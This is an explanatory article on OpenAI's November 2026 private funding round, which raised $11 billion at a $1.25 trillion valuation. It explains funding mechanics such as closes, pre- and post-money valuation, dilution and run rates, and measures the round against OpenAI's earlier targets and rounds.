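# OpenAI's $11 billion raise of November 2026 compared with its earlier targets

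## How does a private funding round work, and what does a valuation measure?

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT, an AI chatbot that had more than 900 million weekly users in the spring of 2026, according to heise's *Record Funding*. It is a private company, which means that no stock exchange lists its shares. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it was still far from profit, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). It also spends heavily on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. OpenAI sells new shares to investors to help cover the costs that its revenue does not. One such sale raised about $11 billion in November 2026, as the first part of a larger funding round.

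The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) defines a funding round in its glossary as a fundraising in which investors put money into a company during a limited period, all on much the same terms. A company selling shares to the general public must normally register the sale with the SEC first and publish its finances. Private rounds are exempt, and under the commonly used exemptions the company files only a brief notice after the first sale. Outsiders therefore learn about a private round mainly from the company's announcements and from anonymous sources who talk to reporters. Much of the confusion about the figures arises because these sources talk at every stage of the deal.

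### From first talks to the last close

A private funding round begins with informal talks between the company and investors. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* described "early talks" about a round that could value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion or more. At this stage the company is finding out what investors might pay and nobody has promised anything, so a figure from such talks is closer to a rumour than to an agreed price.

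The company then sets a target, which is the amount it hopes to raise and the valuation it hopes to get. This is an asking price, and it can rise or fall. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it expected to raise $110 billion, and by the end of March it had raised $122 billion, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Raised $122 Billion at an $852 Billion Valuation*. In the autumn, OpenAI lowered its target by $10 billion after some investors reduced their commitments, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*.

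Whether an investor can reduce a commitment, which is a promise to pay, depends on what the investor has signed. The National Venture Capital Association, the trade body of American start-up investors, publishes a model contract for these sales, the *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2024). A footnote in it explains that the parties usually sign on the day of the closing, so everyone can still back out until then. What a newspaper calls a commitment in the weeks before may be only a strong expression of interest.

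At a close, the investors pay and the company issues the shares, and a round can have several closes. Under the model contract, the company holds an initial closing, or first close, once it has gathered the minimum it needs. It may then sell the remaining shares to further buyers for an agreed period, with 90 days as the suggested length, which the parties can change. Later buyers get the same terms as the first, so if demand falls while the round is open, the company cannot quietly offer them a lower price and will raise less money instead. The template is written for a young company's first large round, and OpenAI's lawyers may have drafted something quite different.

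News reports often call a first close the "first tranche", which can mislead readers. NVCA reserves the word "tranched" for a round in which investors commit the whole sum at the start and pay it in instalments, usually when the company reaches agreed milestones. Such deals are common enough that the association added standard wording for them in October 2025, as Mondaq's *Milestone Money NVCA Standardizes Tranched Financings* recounts. After a first close, by contrast, the rest of the money may not have been promised by anyone.

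OpenAI's round of spring 2026 shows how much of the money in a closed round can be conditional. OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed the round with $122 billion "in committed capital". Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion of that, but $35 billion of Amazon's money was contingent on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Without that $35 billion, OpenAI could count on at most $87 billion. The round had "closed" in the sense that the contracts existed, but a good part of the cash might arrive years later or never.

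Figures from different stages of a funding round are not directly comparable. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported the $11 billion alongside an original target of up to $30 billion. A target covers the whole round, while a first close covers only the part that was ready first, so the difference between them includes both money that investors refused and money that they had not yet decided on. Those two amounts can't be separated until the last close. A target can fairly be compared with an earlier target or with the final total.

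### Pre-money, post-money and dilution

Besides the amount raised, every round has a valuation, which can be stated before or after the new money goes in. Suppose a company with 100 million shares agrees with investors that it is worth $100 million. This is the pre-money valuation, and it makes each share worth $1. The company then sells the investors 10 million new shares for $10 million. It now has $10 million in cash on top of everything it owned before, so its post-money valuation is $110 million.

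The new investors hold 10 million of 110 million shares, or 9.1%. The earlier owners, who used to have all of it, have 90.9%. This loss of share is dilution, and it follows directly from the two sums of money. If V is the pre-money valuation, N the number of old shares and M the money raised, the price of a share is V/N, and the investors receive M ÷ (V/N) = MN/V new shares. Their part of the enlarged company is

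(MN/V) ÷ (N + MN/V) = M ÷ (V + M),

and V + M is the post-money valuation. Hence:

**dilution = money raised ÷ post-money valuation**

The size of an investor's stake depends on whether the quoted valuation is pre-money or post-money. If the $100 million in the example had been the post-money figure, the business would have been worth $90 million before the investment, and the investors would have got 10% for their $10 million. In the SEC glossary's example, $250,000 invested at a $1 million valuation buys 20% of the company if the valuation is pre-money and 25% if it is post-money. The difference is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size, since $11 billion invested at $1.25 trillion buys about 0.9% either way.

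The formula also explains why founders and earlier investors fight over the valuation. To raise $10 million, they give up 5% of the company at a post-money valuation of $200 million and 10% at $100 million.

In an up round, the share price is higher than in the previous round, and in a down round it is lower. The headline valuation can hide a fall in the share price. Suppose the company in the example returns a year later, still with 110 million shares, and investors now value it at $105 million before any new money. Each share has dropped from $1 to about 95 cents, so this is a down round. But if the company sells $20 million of new shares, its post-money valuation will be $125 million, above the old $110 million, and a careless reporter could mistake this for growth. It is safer to compare the new pre-money valuation with the old post-money one, allowing for any shares issued in between,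 for instance to staff.

Some rounds are mainly meant to fund a company until a later event. The Angel Capital Association's *Angel Guidebook Glossary of Terms* defines bridge financing as a limited amount of money that a company raises, typically 6 to 18 months before a public offering or a further private sale. The public offering is usually an initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Investors in a bridge round are betting on the price they will get for their shares once they can sell them on the exchange.

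### A few buyers price the whole company

A valuation of $1.25 trillion is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. It does not mean that anyone has paid or offered that amount. When investors buy 0.9% of a company, the value of the other 99.1% is extrapolated from what they paid.

The same multiplication gives the market capitalisation of a listed company, but a listed company's share price comes from constant trading among many people, and a shareholder who thinks it too high can sell and push it down. Shares in a private company change hands rarely, and the law restricts their resale. An investor who thinks the price of a private round is far too high can do little except decline to invest, which doesn't lower the valuation. The valuation therefore reflects only the views of investors who accepted the price. If the others' doubts show up at, all they do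 is reduce the amount raised, so the size of a round deserves as much attention as its valuation.

Applying one price to all shares is also a problem because the shares are rarely alike. Investors in a private round usually buy preferred stock, which carries rights that the common stock held by founders and employees lacks. The best known is the liquidation preference, a right to be paid before other owners if the company is sold or liquidated.

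The investors who paid $10 million for 10 million shares might also have the right to get their money back first. If a buyer later takes the whole company for $220 million, they don't need this right, because an equal split gives every share $2. If the buyer pays only $50 million, an equal split would give every share 45 cents, but the new investors take their $10 million first and the old owners divide the remaining $40 million, at 40 cents a share. The new shares do as well as the old ones in a good sale and much better in a bad one, so part of the dollar that investors paid for each share was for this protection. If an old share, which lacks the protection, is really worth 80 cents, the company is worth 100 million × $0.80 plus 10 million × $1, which is $90 million, and the headline figure of $110 million is 22% too high.

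In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) used terms from legal filings to model the price of each class of shares separately at 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported post-money valuations were on average 48% above the model's fair value, and 14 companies had valuations more than double their fair value. Common shares were overvalued by 56%. The gap came partly from strong protections for the newest investors: 30% of the companies had put them ahead of all other shareholders for payment, 24% had let them veto a stock market listing at a lower price than they had paid, and 15% had guaranteed them a return at the IPO. After adjustment for such terms, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

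This result doesn't justify cutting OpenAI's valuation by 48%, because fair value here is a model's estimate, the companies studied were far smaller, and the size of the correction depends on the rights a company's latest investors obtained. It is more certain that the correction should be downward, since new investors in a private company rarely accept weaker rights than common shareholders have. A company can therefore maintain its headline valuation in a hard market by offering new investors better terms instead of a lower price, so two rounds at the same valuation may not be equally good for existing shareholders.

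### Run rate, operating loss and cash burn

Investors judge a price against the business, and for a company that is growing fast the usual yardstick is the run rate, also called annualised revenue. As the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) explains, companies typically take the revenue of the latest month and multiply it by 12. The result answers the question of what a year would bring if every month were like the last one. For a growing company it can be far more than the revenue actually earned in the year. If monthly revenue climbs by $1 million a month, from $1 million in January to $12 million in December, then

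revenue earned in the year = 1 + 2 + … + 12 = $78 million, while the December run rate = 12 × 12 = $144 million.

In the spring of 2026, heise reported that OpenAI was taking in roughly $2 billion a month in revenue, an annual run rate of about $24 billion. Its revenue for the whole of 2025 was $13.1 billion, according to a CNBC figure that The AI Track repeats. Both figures are correct, but the run rate is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, while the 2025 figure is a full year's revenue.

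A run rate can also mislead if the month it is based on was unusual. Willison cites an anonymous Axios story about a company that spent half a billion dollars in a month on Claude, the AI model of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, because it forgot to cap its staff's use. Multiplied by 12, that spending would add $6 billion to Anthropic's run rate. The choice of period also affects the result. OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 annualises to $40 billion, but in October the company gave its annualised revenue as about $50 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. The October figure implies about $4.2 billion a month, compared with an average of $3.3 billion over the quarter.

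An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue under accounting rules. These costs include some that involve no payment, such as shares the company gives its staff. Companies often quote an "adjusted" loss that leaves some of them out, and reports can easily drop the word "adjusted". Landymore gives OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter as $10.9 billion. That is the adjusted figure, which excludes $2.6 billion of staff shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. With those shares included, the loss is about $13.5 billion. Even on the adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter.

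Cash burn is the cash that a company spends beyond what it takes in over a period, and it can be well below or well above the operating loss. Shares given to staff add to the operating loss but use no cash, because the existing owners pay for them through dilution. Equipment can use cash long before its full cost appears in the operating loss. If a company pays $50 million for computers and expects them to last five years, the cash leaves at once, but its accounts may spread the cost at $10 million a year. 金融界 warns against treating OpenAI's loss as the cash that left the company. How long new money will last depends on the cash burn.

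Future bills are harder to see in these figures. A compute commitment is a contract or an announced plan to buy or rent compute over several years. Unlike an investor's commitment, it means the company must pay money out, or at least plans to. Apart from deposits and other advance payments, it adds to the operating loss and cash burn only as the chips and data centres come into use and the bills fall due.

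## What did OpenAI raise in November 2026, and where does the round stand?

On Friday 6 November 2026, investors wired about $11 billion to OpenAI in a deal that values the company at $1.25 trillion. This was the first close of a round that OpenAI hoped would reach $20 billion. In early December the round was still open, and the reported total was still about $11 billion. Almost everything public about the deal comes from unnamed sources, so the reliability of each figure depends on how many sources gave it and how much they could have known.

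### From promises to cash

OpenAI had set Friday 30 October as the deadline for investors to commit, according to the Financial Times report that Dina relays. That day, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its target to about $20 billion and that the first close would probably bring in less. The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that OpenAI had raised $11 billion so far, according to a Russian summary of its story, Kommersant's *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд в последнем раунде* (2026).

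The cash arrived a week after Kommersant reported in a headline that OpenAI had raised it. During that week, investors who had not signed a contract could still withdraw, and it is not public whether OpenAI's investors had signed. They had some reason to hesitate, because the Nasdaq, a stock index heavy in technology companies, fell 2.9% on the day of the deadline and closed 7.8% below its record of 6 October. The amount received still matched the Wall Street Journal's figure, at least to the nearest billion. The investors who cut their commitments during the sell-off had apparently done so before the deadline, and the rest paid.

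Bloomberg first reported the payment. Its sources said that OpenAI had received the money that same day and that the round could nearly double in the coming weeks, growing by up to $9 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). A source then confirmed the $11 billion and the valuation to Reuters. Two investors told Reuters the original target and named two of the participants.

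Three news organisations reported the same figure within eight days. Their reports may not be fully independent, because few people know the terms of a private deal and the reporters may have spoken to some of the same ones. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the lower target at the end of October, and Reuters' story on the November close includes no comment from the company. However, the reported figure did not change between the deadline and the payment, and the Financial Times was still using it in December after talking to six people familiar with the fundraising. Without a public filing, figures about private companies are rarely much better confirmed than this.

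### Who the investors are

Bloomberg's sources for the payment did not name the backers. Deutscher guesses that Microsoft may have taken part, since it had joined at least four of OpenAI's earlier rounds. The names come from Reuters and from two Financial Times reports, one at the deadline and one on 1 December. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) gives the second list, which does not include Microsoft.

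| Investor | Financial Times, 30 October, via Dina | Reuters, 6 November | Financial Times, 1 December, via Faisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi | Likely one of the largest backers | Took part in the $11 billion | Expected in the round |
| SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor | – | Took part in the $11 billion | Expected in the round |
| Coatue, an American investment firm | Planned to invest | – | Expected in the round |
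| Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, American venture capital firms | Planned to invest | – | Expected in the round |

According to the two investors cited by Reuters, SoftBank and MGX provided some of the money that arrived on 6 November. The four American firms may well have paid on the same day. The word "expected" in the December list doesn't rule that out, because the list also includes SoftBank and MGX, which had already paid if the two investors were right. None of these reports gives an amount for any single investor, so we can't tell how much of the $11 billion came from the Gulf or how much the American firms still have to put in.

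According to the October report, the United Arab Emirates investors' part of the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. If OpenAI used the option, the Emirates could gain a large customer for their data centres as well as a shareholding. An investor with a second way to profit can accept a higher share price than one who has only the shares, so the Emirati money is somewhat weaker evidence than the other investors' money that OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion.

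SoftBank's participation also deserves less weight. According to Chowdhry's *OpenAI*, SoftBank and Andreessen Horowitz had both already backed the round that closed in March. An existing shareholder has an interest in keeping the share price up and the company well funded until it goes public, so it can have good reasons to buy at a price that would put off a new investor.

### StartupCafe's version

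By Monday 9 November, the Romanian business site StartupCafe had reported the raise in *OpenAI (ChatGPT) a obținut 11 miliarde dolari finanțare* (2026). The article credits Reuters, by way of the Romanian news agency News.ro, and notes that Bloomberg had the story first. It accurately summarizes what Reuters had, which was the $11 billion and the valuation from one source, the original targets from two investors, and the participation of SoftBank and MGX. It adds no new source for the $11 billion figure.

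The headline says that OpenAI obtained $11 billion at a value below "initial estimates". This is a little misleading, since the higher valuation was OpenAI's asking price, not an estimate of what the company was worth. The headline also doesn't mention that the sum was below OpenAI's target. The text compares the $11 billion with the original target of up to $30 billion, but omits the cut to $20 billion, which the Financial Times had reported ten days earlier. The article calls the $11 billion the first part of a round, so a Romanian reader would have learned that more money might come, but not that OpenAI had stopped aiming for $30 billion.

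StartupCafe attributes the lower valuation to investors' growing caution about AI companies, amid worries about huge infrastructure spending and doubtful returns. Reuters had written only that sentiment towards AI companies had cooled in the past month, with lower expectations for Anthropic's stock market listing as its example. The point about infrastructure must have been added later, by either News.ro or StartupCafe, and the article names no investor or analyst who holds that view. StartupCafe's article therefore can't count as evidence for the explanation, but the explanation may still be correct. Kommersant's summary of the Wall Street Journal also cites more cautious investors, though it connects the sell-off in technology shares with weak results at Google, Amazon and Intel.

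The article discusses infrastructure only for the industry as a whole. It does not cover how much compute OpenAI plans to buy or whether a smaller round would change those plans.

### The report of $15 billion

On the morning of Thursday 12 November, Wall St. Engine, an X account that posts market news, wrote that OpenAI had raised a higher sum, $15 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and credited CNBC. Four minutes later the prediction market Kalshi posted the same sum on X without a source. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduces the Wall St. Engine post, its only listed source, under a headline that presents the figure as fact.

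OpenAI has raised $11 billion, or 55% of its reduced target, and needs $9 billion more. If it had raised $15 billion, it would have filled 75% of the target and would need another $5 billion.

The $15 billion figure credited to CNBC is unconfirmed without CNBC's own report, and the $11 billion figure has much better support. If OpenAI had received $15 billion by 12 November, the Financial Times should not have found about $11 billion in December, because investors do not normally get their money back three weeks after wiring it. If investors had promised another $4 billion for a later close, CNBC may have included it, while the Financial Times counted only what the first close had brought in. The $15 billion figure could also be a mistake, by CNBC or by the account that credited it.

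The $11 billion is the amount of the first close, so it does not necessarily include promises that investors made afterwards. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) subtracts the first close from the target to get a gap of about $9 billion, and notes that it relies on publicly known figures. The true gap in early December may have been smaller.

### Looking for the other $9 billion

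In late October, before the first close, OpenAI told its shareholders that it would raise the rest of the money within weeks from wealthy individuals and family offices, which manage the fortunes of single rich families, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Kommersant. The Financial Times reported that individuals would be able to buy in through a "retail offering" after the first close. This offering was meant for wealthy people rather than the general public, and American rules generally reserve private share sales of this kind for investors who pass a test of wealth or income.

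OpenAI also raised money from individuals through banks in its March round. Chowdhry puts the amount at more than $3 billion, about 2.5% of the $122 billion total. To fill the new round on their own, individuals would have to invest about three times as much, at a valuation almost 50% higher.

By December there was little sign that the wealthy clients OpenAI was counting on would invest. According to Faisal, a financial adviser told the Financial Times that not one wealthy client had shown interest in the round, and spoke of "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors to get it done. Both claims come from this one unnamed adviser, who may have a handful of clients or several hundred, and other advisers may have found more interest. The adviser would know firsthand what wealthy clients want, but may have heard about the pressure on existing investors only from others.

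Individuals who invested after the first close were to pay the same price as earlier investors. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved. Anyone who agrees with them would do better to wait and buy the shares on the stock exchange.

The Financial Times reported on 1 December that OpenAI had extended the window for commitments because it was struggling to fill the round. The reported total was $11 billion on 30 October and still about $11 billion a month later, although OpenAI had told its shareholders to expect the rest within weeks. This lack of progress is a stronger sign of difficulty than the extension, which is not alarming in itself. The 90 days suggested in NVCA's model contract would run until 4 February 2027, though OpenAI may have agreed on a different period.

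OpenAI had also wanted to close the round before Anthropic went public, because the two companies draw on similar investors, according to a Reuters story that Dina cites. It had completed only the first close when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for its own IPO in June and at first expected to list in 2026. It now plans to list in the first half of 2027, so the new money has to last longer than it would have under the earlier timetable.

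OpenAI responded to the December report by telling the Financial Times that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter and that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying customers. These figures support the case for investing, but neither Faisal nor Radar Digital, whose accounts date from 2 December, reports that OpenAI disputed the $11 billion or denied extending the window.

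## What had OpenAI asked for, and how large is the shortfall?

OpenAI turned to private investors in the autumn of 2026 because it had put off its IPO. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune on 12 September that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). In a Bloomberg TV interview on 29 September, he said this was because OpenAI was adjusting to a new level of AI capability and the safety requirements that came with it, and wanted to make some of its next decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company". The Straits Times (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's report of that day as *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*, adds that Altman expected investors to be patient about the listing.

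Listed companies do face the pressure Altman described, because they report results every quarter and their share prices can fall within minutes of bad news. The day before the interview, OpenAI had cancelled the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed internal safety tests. An unlisted company can hold back a finished product more easily. Altman had also endorsed a plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow work on the most advanced models and bring in independent evaluators. Shareholders who had invested for fast growth might have objected to that too.

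Safety is unlikely to fully explain the delay. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it "will be a public company in 2027" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). A 2026 listing therefore already looked doubtful a month before Altman ruled it out, and the cancelled launch came too late to have caused the delay. Anthropic faced similar questions about safety but went ahead with its IPO in November. OpenAI also had a financial reason to wait, because an IPO would have required it to publish its accounts while it was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue.

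Bloomberg's sources described the new funding as a bridge round that would give OpenAI capital in place of an IPO. One person told Bloomberg in mid-September that the money could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters. It could also pay for more acquisitions. CNBC's sources later called the round an "opportunistic" bridge, which suggests OpenAI was taking the money because it was available, not because the company was short of cash. That description fitted the start of the process, when investors approached OpenAI, according to the Financial Times.

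### From $1.5 trillion to $1.25 trillion in five weeks

The investors who approached OpenAI proposed a valuation of $1.2 trillion. The New York Times reported that OpenAI believed it was worth at least $1.5 trillion and pointed to its latest models and growing demand for its coding tool, Codex. By the end of September, OpenAI was asking for at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion. Citing The Information, Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* that no investor had yet signed a term sheet, a short document that sets out a deal's main terms before the full contract.

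OpenAI kept to roughly this valuation for three weeks. On 19 October Reuters reported that it was seeking commitments at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Reported OpenAI Funding Talks Put $1.25 Trillion Contract in Focus* (2026). Three days later the valuation was down to $1.25 trillion. The Financial Times, which had seen documents about the round, reported that some investors had objected to the higher figure.

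| Date (2026) | Reported by | Amount | Valuation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Financial Times, via Dina | Not given | About $1.2 trillion | Early talks, started by investors |
| 16 September | New York Times, via Dina | Not given | At least $1.5 trillion | OpenAI's own view of its worth |
| 29 September | Bloomberg, via The Straits Times | At least $30 billion | Around $1.4 trillion, pre-money | OpenAI's ask, in early talks |
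| 19 October | Reuters, via EconoTimes | Roughly $30 billion | Above $1.4 trillion | OpenAI's ask, now seeking commitments |
| 22 October | CNBC and Bloomberg, via Dina | Up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion, pre-money | Lower ask, with a deadline for signatures |
| 30 October | Financial Times, via Dina | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Reduced target |

OpenAI lowered its price first, then the amount it sought. On 22 October, CNBC's sources said the company was close to raising up to $30 billion at the new price, though it had not settled the final size. It wanted signatures by the end of the following week, but when that deadline came, the target was $20 billion.

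Demand shrank after the price cut, although a lower price normally attracts more buyers. Investors may have become more cautious within the week as AI shares fell, which fits the reduced commitments that the Financial Times reported. OpenAI may also never have been as close to $30 billion as CNBC's sources believed.

### Why reports disagree about the original target

Two investors told Reuters at the first close in November that OpenAI had initially sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The Financial Times reported in December that OpenAI had wanted a valuation of "at least" $1.4 trillion in September, along with $30 billion of new money, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). The size of the fall in valuation therefore depends on the account.

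The $1.5 trillion and $1.4 trillion valuations can both be right, because they seem to describe different moments. In mid-September OpenAI valued itself at $1.5 trillion or more but had no known target for the amount it would raise. The $1.4 trillion figure is the first valuation that any outlet reported together with an amount to be raised. The two investors Reuters cited may have taken part in the earlier conversations and remembered the higher figure. The difference can't come from mixing up pre-money and post-money valuations, since adding $30 billion to $1.4 trillion gives only $1.43 trillion. But that sum might explain why some reports put the valuation "around" $1.4 trillion and others "above" it.

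The reports agree on a figure of $30 billion but differ on whether it was a minimum, a maximum or an approximate amount. Bloomberg wrote "at least" $30 billion. The next morning, Rao (2026), in *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*, credited Bloomberg but dropped "at least". By late October, some reports said "up to" $30 billion and others "around" $30 billion, a discrepancy that AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026) points out. In November, Reuters described "up to $30 billion" as the original target.

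Rao's shorter version is ordinary simplification. The change from "at least" to "up to" probably means OpenAI really did lower its target, because the October figures came from new reporting at a later stage of the deal. Any sum below $30 billion misses a target of "at least $30 billion", while almost any sum technically meets one of "up to $30 billion". Reuters' wording therefore makes the original target look more modest than Bloomberg's report did at the time.

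### Does the $1.25 trillion include the new money?

CNBC reported on 22 October that the $1.25 trillion did not include the new money, which makes it a pre-money valuation. But *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), an article on the investment news site HedgeCo.Net, cites the Financial Times for a valuation of $1.25 trillion "on a post-money basis", which would include the new money.

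The $1.25 trillion valuation is more likely pre-money than post-money. Bloomberg's earlier figure of $1.4 trillion excluded the new money, and Bloomberg put the later cut at $150 billion, exactly the difference between the two valuations, so both should be on the same basis. If $1.25 trillion had included $30 billion of new money, the comparable cut would have been $180 billion.

The structure of the round also supports this. Since later buyers were to pay the same price as the first, OpenAI could fix the pre-money valuation in advance, but the post-money valuation would rise as money came in. With a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, the post-money valuation was $1.261 trillion after the first close and would be $1.27 trillion if the round reached $20 billion.

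In early November, Friar said on the record that the round was still open and valued OpenAI at almost one and a half times the March figure, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). That fits the reported price of $1.25 trillion, which is 1.47 times March's $852 billion. Her remark is too imprecise to show whether that price is pre-money or post-money, but this matters little because the two readings differ by less than 2% with a target of $20 billion.

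### How far the round fell short

The size of the shortfall depends on which figure one measures it from and on whether OpenAI raises the rest of the $20 billion. The table therefore gives the gap both for the first close alone and for a full round.

| Measured from | $11 billion raised so far | $20 billion, if the round fills | Price of $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' approach in mid-September: $1.2 trillion | – | – | 4% above |
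| OpenAI's own view, 16 September: $1.5 trillion | – | – | 17% below |
| Ask of 29 September: $30 billion at $1.4 trillion | 63% below | 33% below | 11% below |
| Ask of 22 October: $30 billion at $1.25 trillion | 63% below | 33% below | Same |
| Target of 30 October: $20 billion at $1.25 trillion | 45% below | On target | Same |

OpenAI will end up between 33% and 63% short of $30 billion, unless it raises more than its reduced target. The 63% assumes that no more money arrives after the first close. If the unconfirmed report of $15 billion is correct, the shortfall is already down to 50%. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI hoped in September to raise "at least" $30 billion, so the shortfall against those hopes could be somewhat larger than the table shows.

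The percentages for price are somewhat less certain. Neither the Financial Times nor the New York Times appears to have specified whether the $1.2 trillion that investors proposed included their own money. If it did, and they had about $30 billion in mind, their pre-money figure was $1.17 trillion, and OpenAI ended up about 7% above it instead of 4%. The Information described that week's talks as being about "$1.2 trillion or more", so some investors may have been willing to go higher.

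### What the lower price costs

A price cut of $150 billion sounds much worse than a shortfall of $19 billion in cash, but it costs OpenAI's owners little. The reason is that the round is tiny compared with the company. By the dilution formula, selling $30 billion of shares would have cost the existing owners

30 ÷ (1,400 + 30) = 2.1% of the company at $1.4 trillion, and

30 ÷ (1,250 + 30) = 2.3% at $1.25 trillion.

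The lower price increases existing owners' dilution by about a quarter of a percentage point. An investor who owned 10% of OpenAI before the round would have had 9.79% afterwards at the higher price and 9.77% at the lower one. With only $11 billion raised, dilution is 0.9%, so the owners have given up less of the company than they expected to, but the company has less cash.

One can also split the missing $19 billion into a part due to price and a part due to demand. Suppose OpenAI had sold exactly as many shares as it planned to sell at $1.4 trillion, but at the lower price. It would have received

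$30 billion × 1.25 ÷ 1.4 = $26.8 billion.

The price cut therefore accounts for $3.2 billion of the gap. The other $15.8 billion, about five-sixths of the gap, is missing because investors have not bought the shares. At the first close, they had bought about 41% of the shares that OpenAI had meant to sell in September. If the round reaches $20 billion, they will have bought about 75%.

The price still matters for other reasons. Staff and earlier investors may have made plans assuming their shares were worth more, and a company that pays for acquisitions with its own shares must hand over more of them when the price is lower. Buyers in the IPO will also have a lower figure to start from. But nobody had agreed to pay $1.4 trillion, so the owners have lost only a hoped-for valuation. The $19 billion cash shortfall is different because OpenAI needs the money to pay its bills. It is about 1.7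 times the company's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter.

### Was the target only an opening bid?

Companies raising money, like other sellers, usually ask for more than they expect to get. OpenAI could have asked for $1.4 trillion to leave itself room to come down. It had signed nothing at the time, and Bloomberg's sources warned that the talks were early and the terms could change. On this view, the headlines compare a deal with an opening request, and the shortfall is weak evidence of what investors think of OpenAI.

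This objection is largely right about the price. In mid-September OpenAI and the investors were about $300 billion apart, at $1.5 trillion and $1.2 trillion. They settled at $1.25 trillion, so OpenAI got only about a sixth of the difference. That is a weak result for OpenAI, but it doesn't show that investors came to think less of the company, because none of the September reports says they had offered $1.4 trillion.

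OpenAI also had a reason to ask for a high price regardless of what it expected to get. A valuation of $1.4 trillion could have put it back above Anthropic's latest private valuation, as The Straits Times notes. Some of the people who talked to reporters may also have wanted the round to look popular. One told Bloomberg that investors were leading the demand, which a seller would want other buyers to hear. An investor who wanted a lower price had as much reason to tell reporters about the resistance to $1.4 trillion.

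Haggling may not explain the whole price cut, however, because investors received a lower revenue figure during the talks. At the start of October, Dina reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, OpenAI gave investors a figure of about $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Investors would have paid 20 times the old revenue figure at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but they paid 25 times the new one at $1.25 trillion. The price therefore rose relative to revenue, and an investor who had found the first offer fair had good reason to find the second expensive.

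The objection is much weaker for the amount of money sought. Asking for too high a price gives a seller room for concessions, but asking for too much money mainly risks making the round look like a failure. A company that cares about appearances does better to name a modest sum and then exceed it. OpenAI has tended to do this. Landymore writes that it has historically had little trouble raising more than it aimed for, and its spring round grew from an expected $110 billion to $122 billion. If its targets are usually cautious, missing one by at least a third is more surprising than it would be for a company that always asks for far more than it expects to get.

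OpenAI was still seeking up to $30 billion in its offer of 22 October, which came after investors had won their argument about the price and gave them about a week to sign, so the figure was no longer an opening bid. This offer is the fairest reported baseline for judging demand because it leaves out most of the bargaining. Measured against it, there is no shortfall in price, but the shortfall in size is as large as before. However, $30 billion was a ceiling, and OpenAI may privately have expected something like $25 billion. Even then, a full round of $20 billion would be a fifth short, and the $11 billion first close would be 56% short.

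According to Faisal, OpenAI was still trying to fill the $20 billion round in December, after raising $11 billion. If the round was really "opportunistic", though, the company might have been content with less, taking only what was available at a price it liked.

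## How does the round compare with OpenAI's earlier ones?

Even the $30 billion that OpenAI sought in September would have been less than it raised in either of its two previous rounds. The table's amounts and post-money valuations for the earlier rounds come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). The pre-money valuation for 2025 comes from SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). The last row assumes that $1.25 trillion is a pre-money valuation, which is the more likely reading.

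| Round | Amount | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $150 billion | $157 billion | 4.2% |
| Announced March 2025 | $40 billion | $260 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% |
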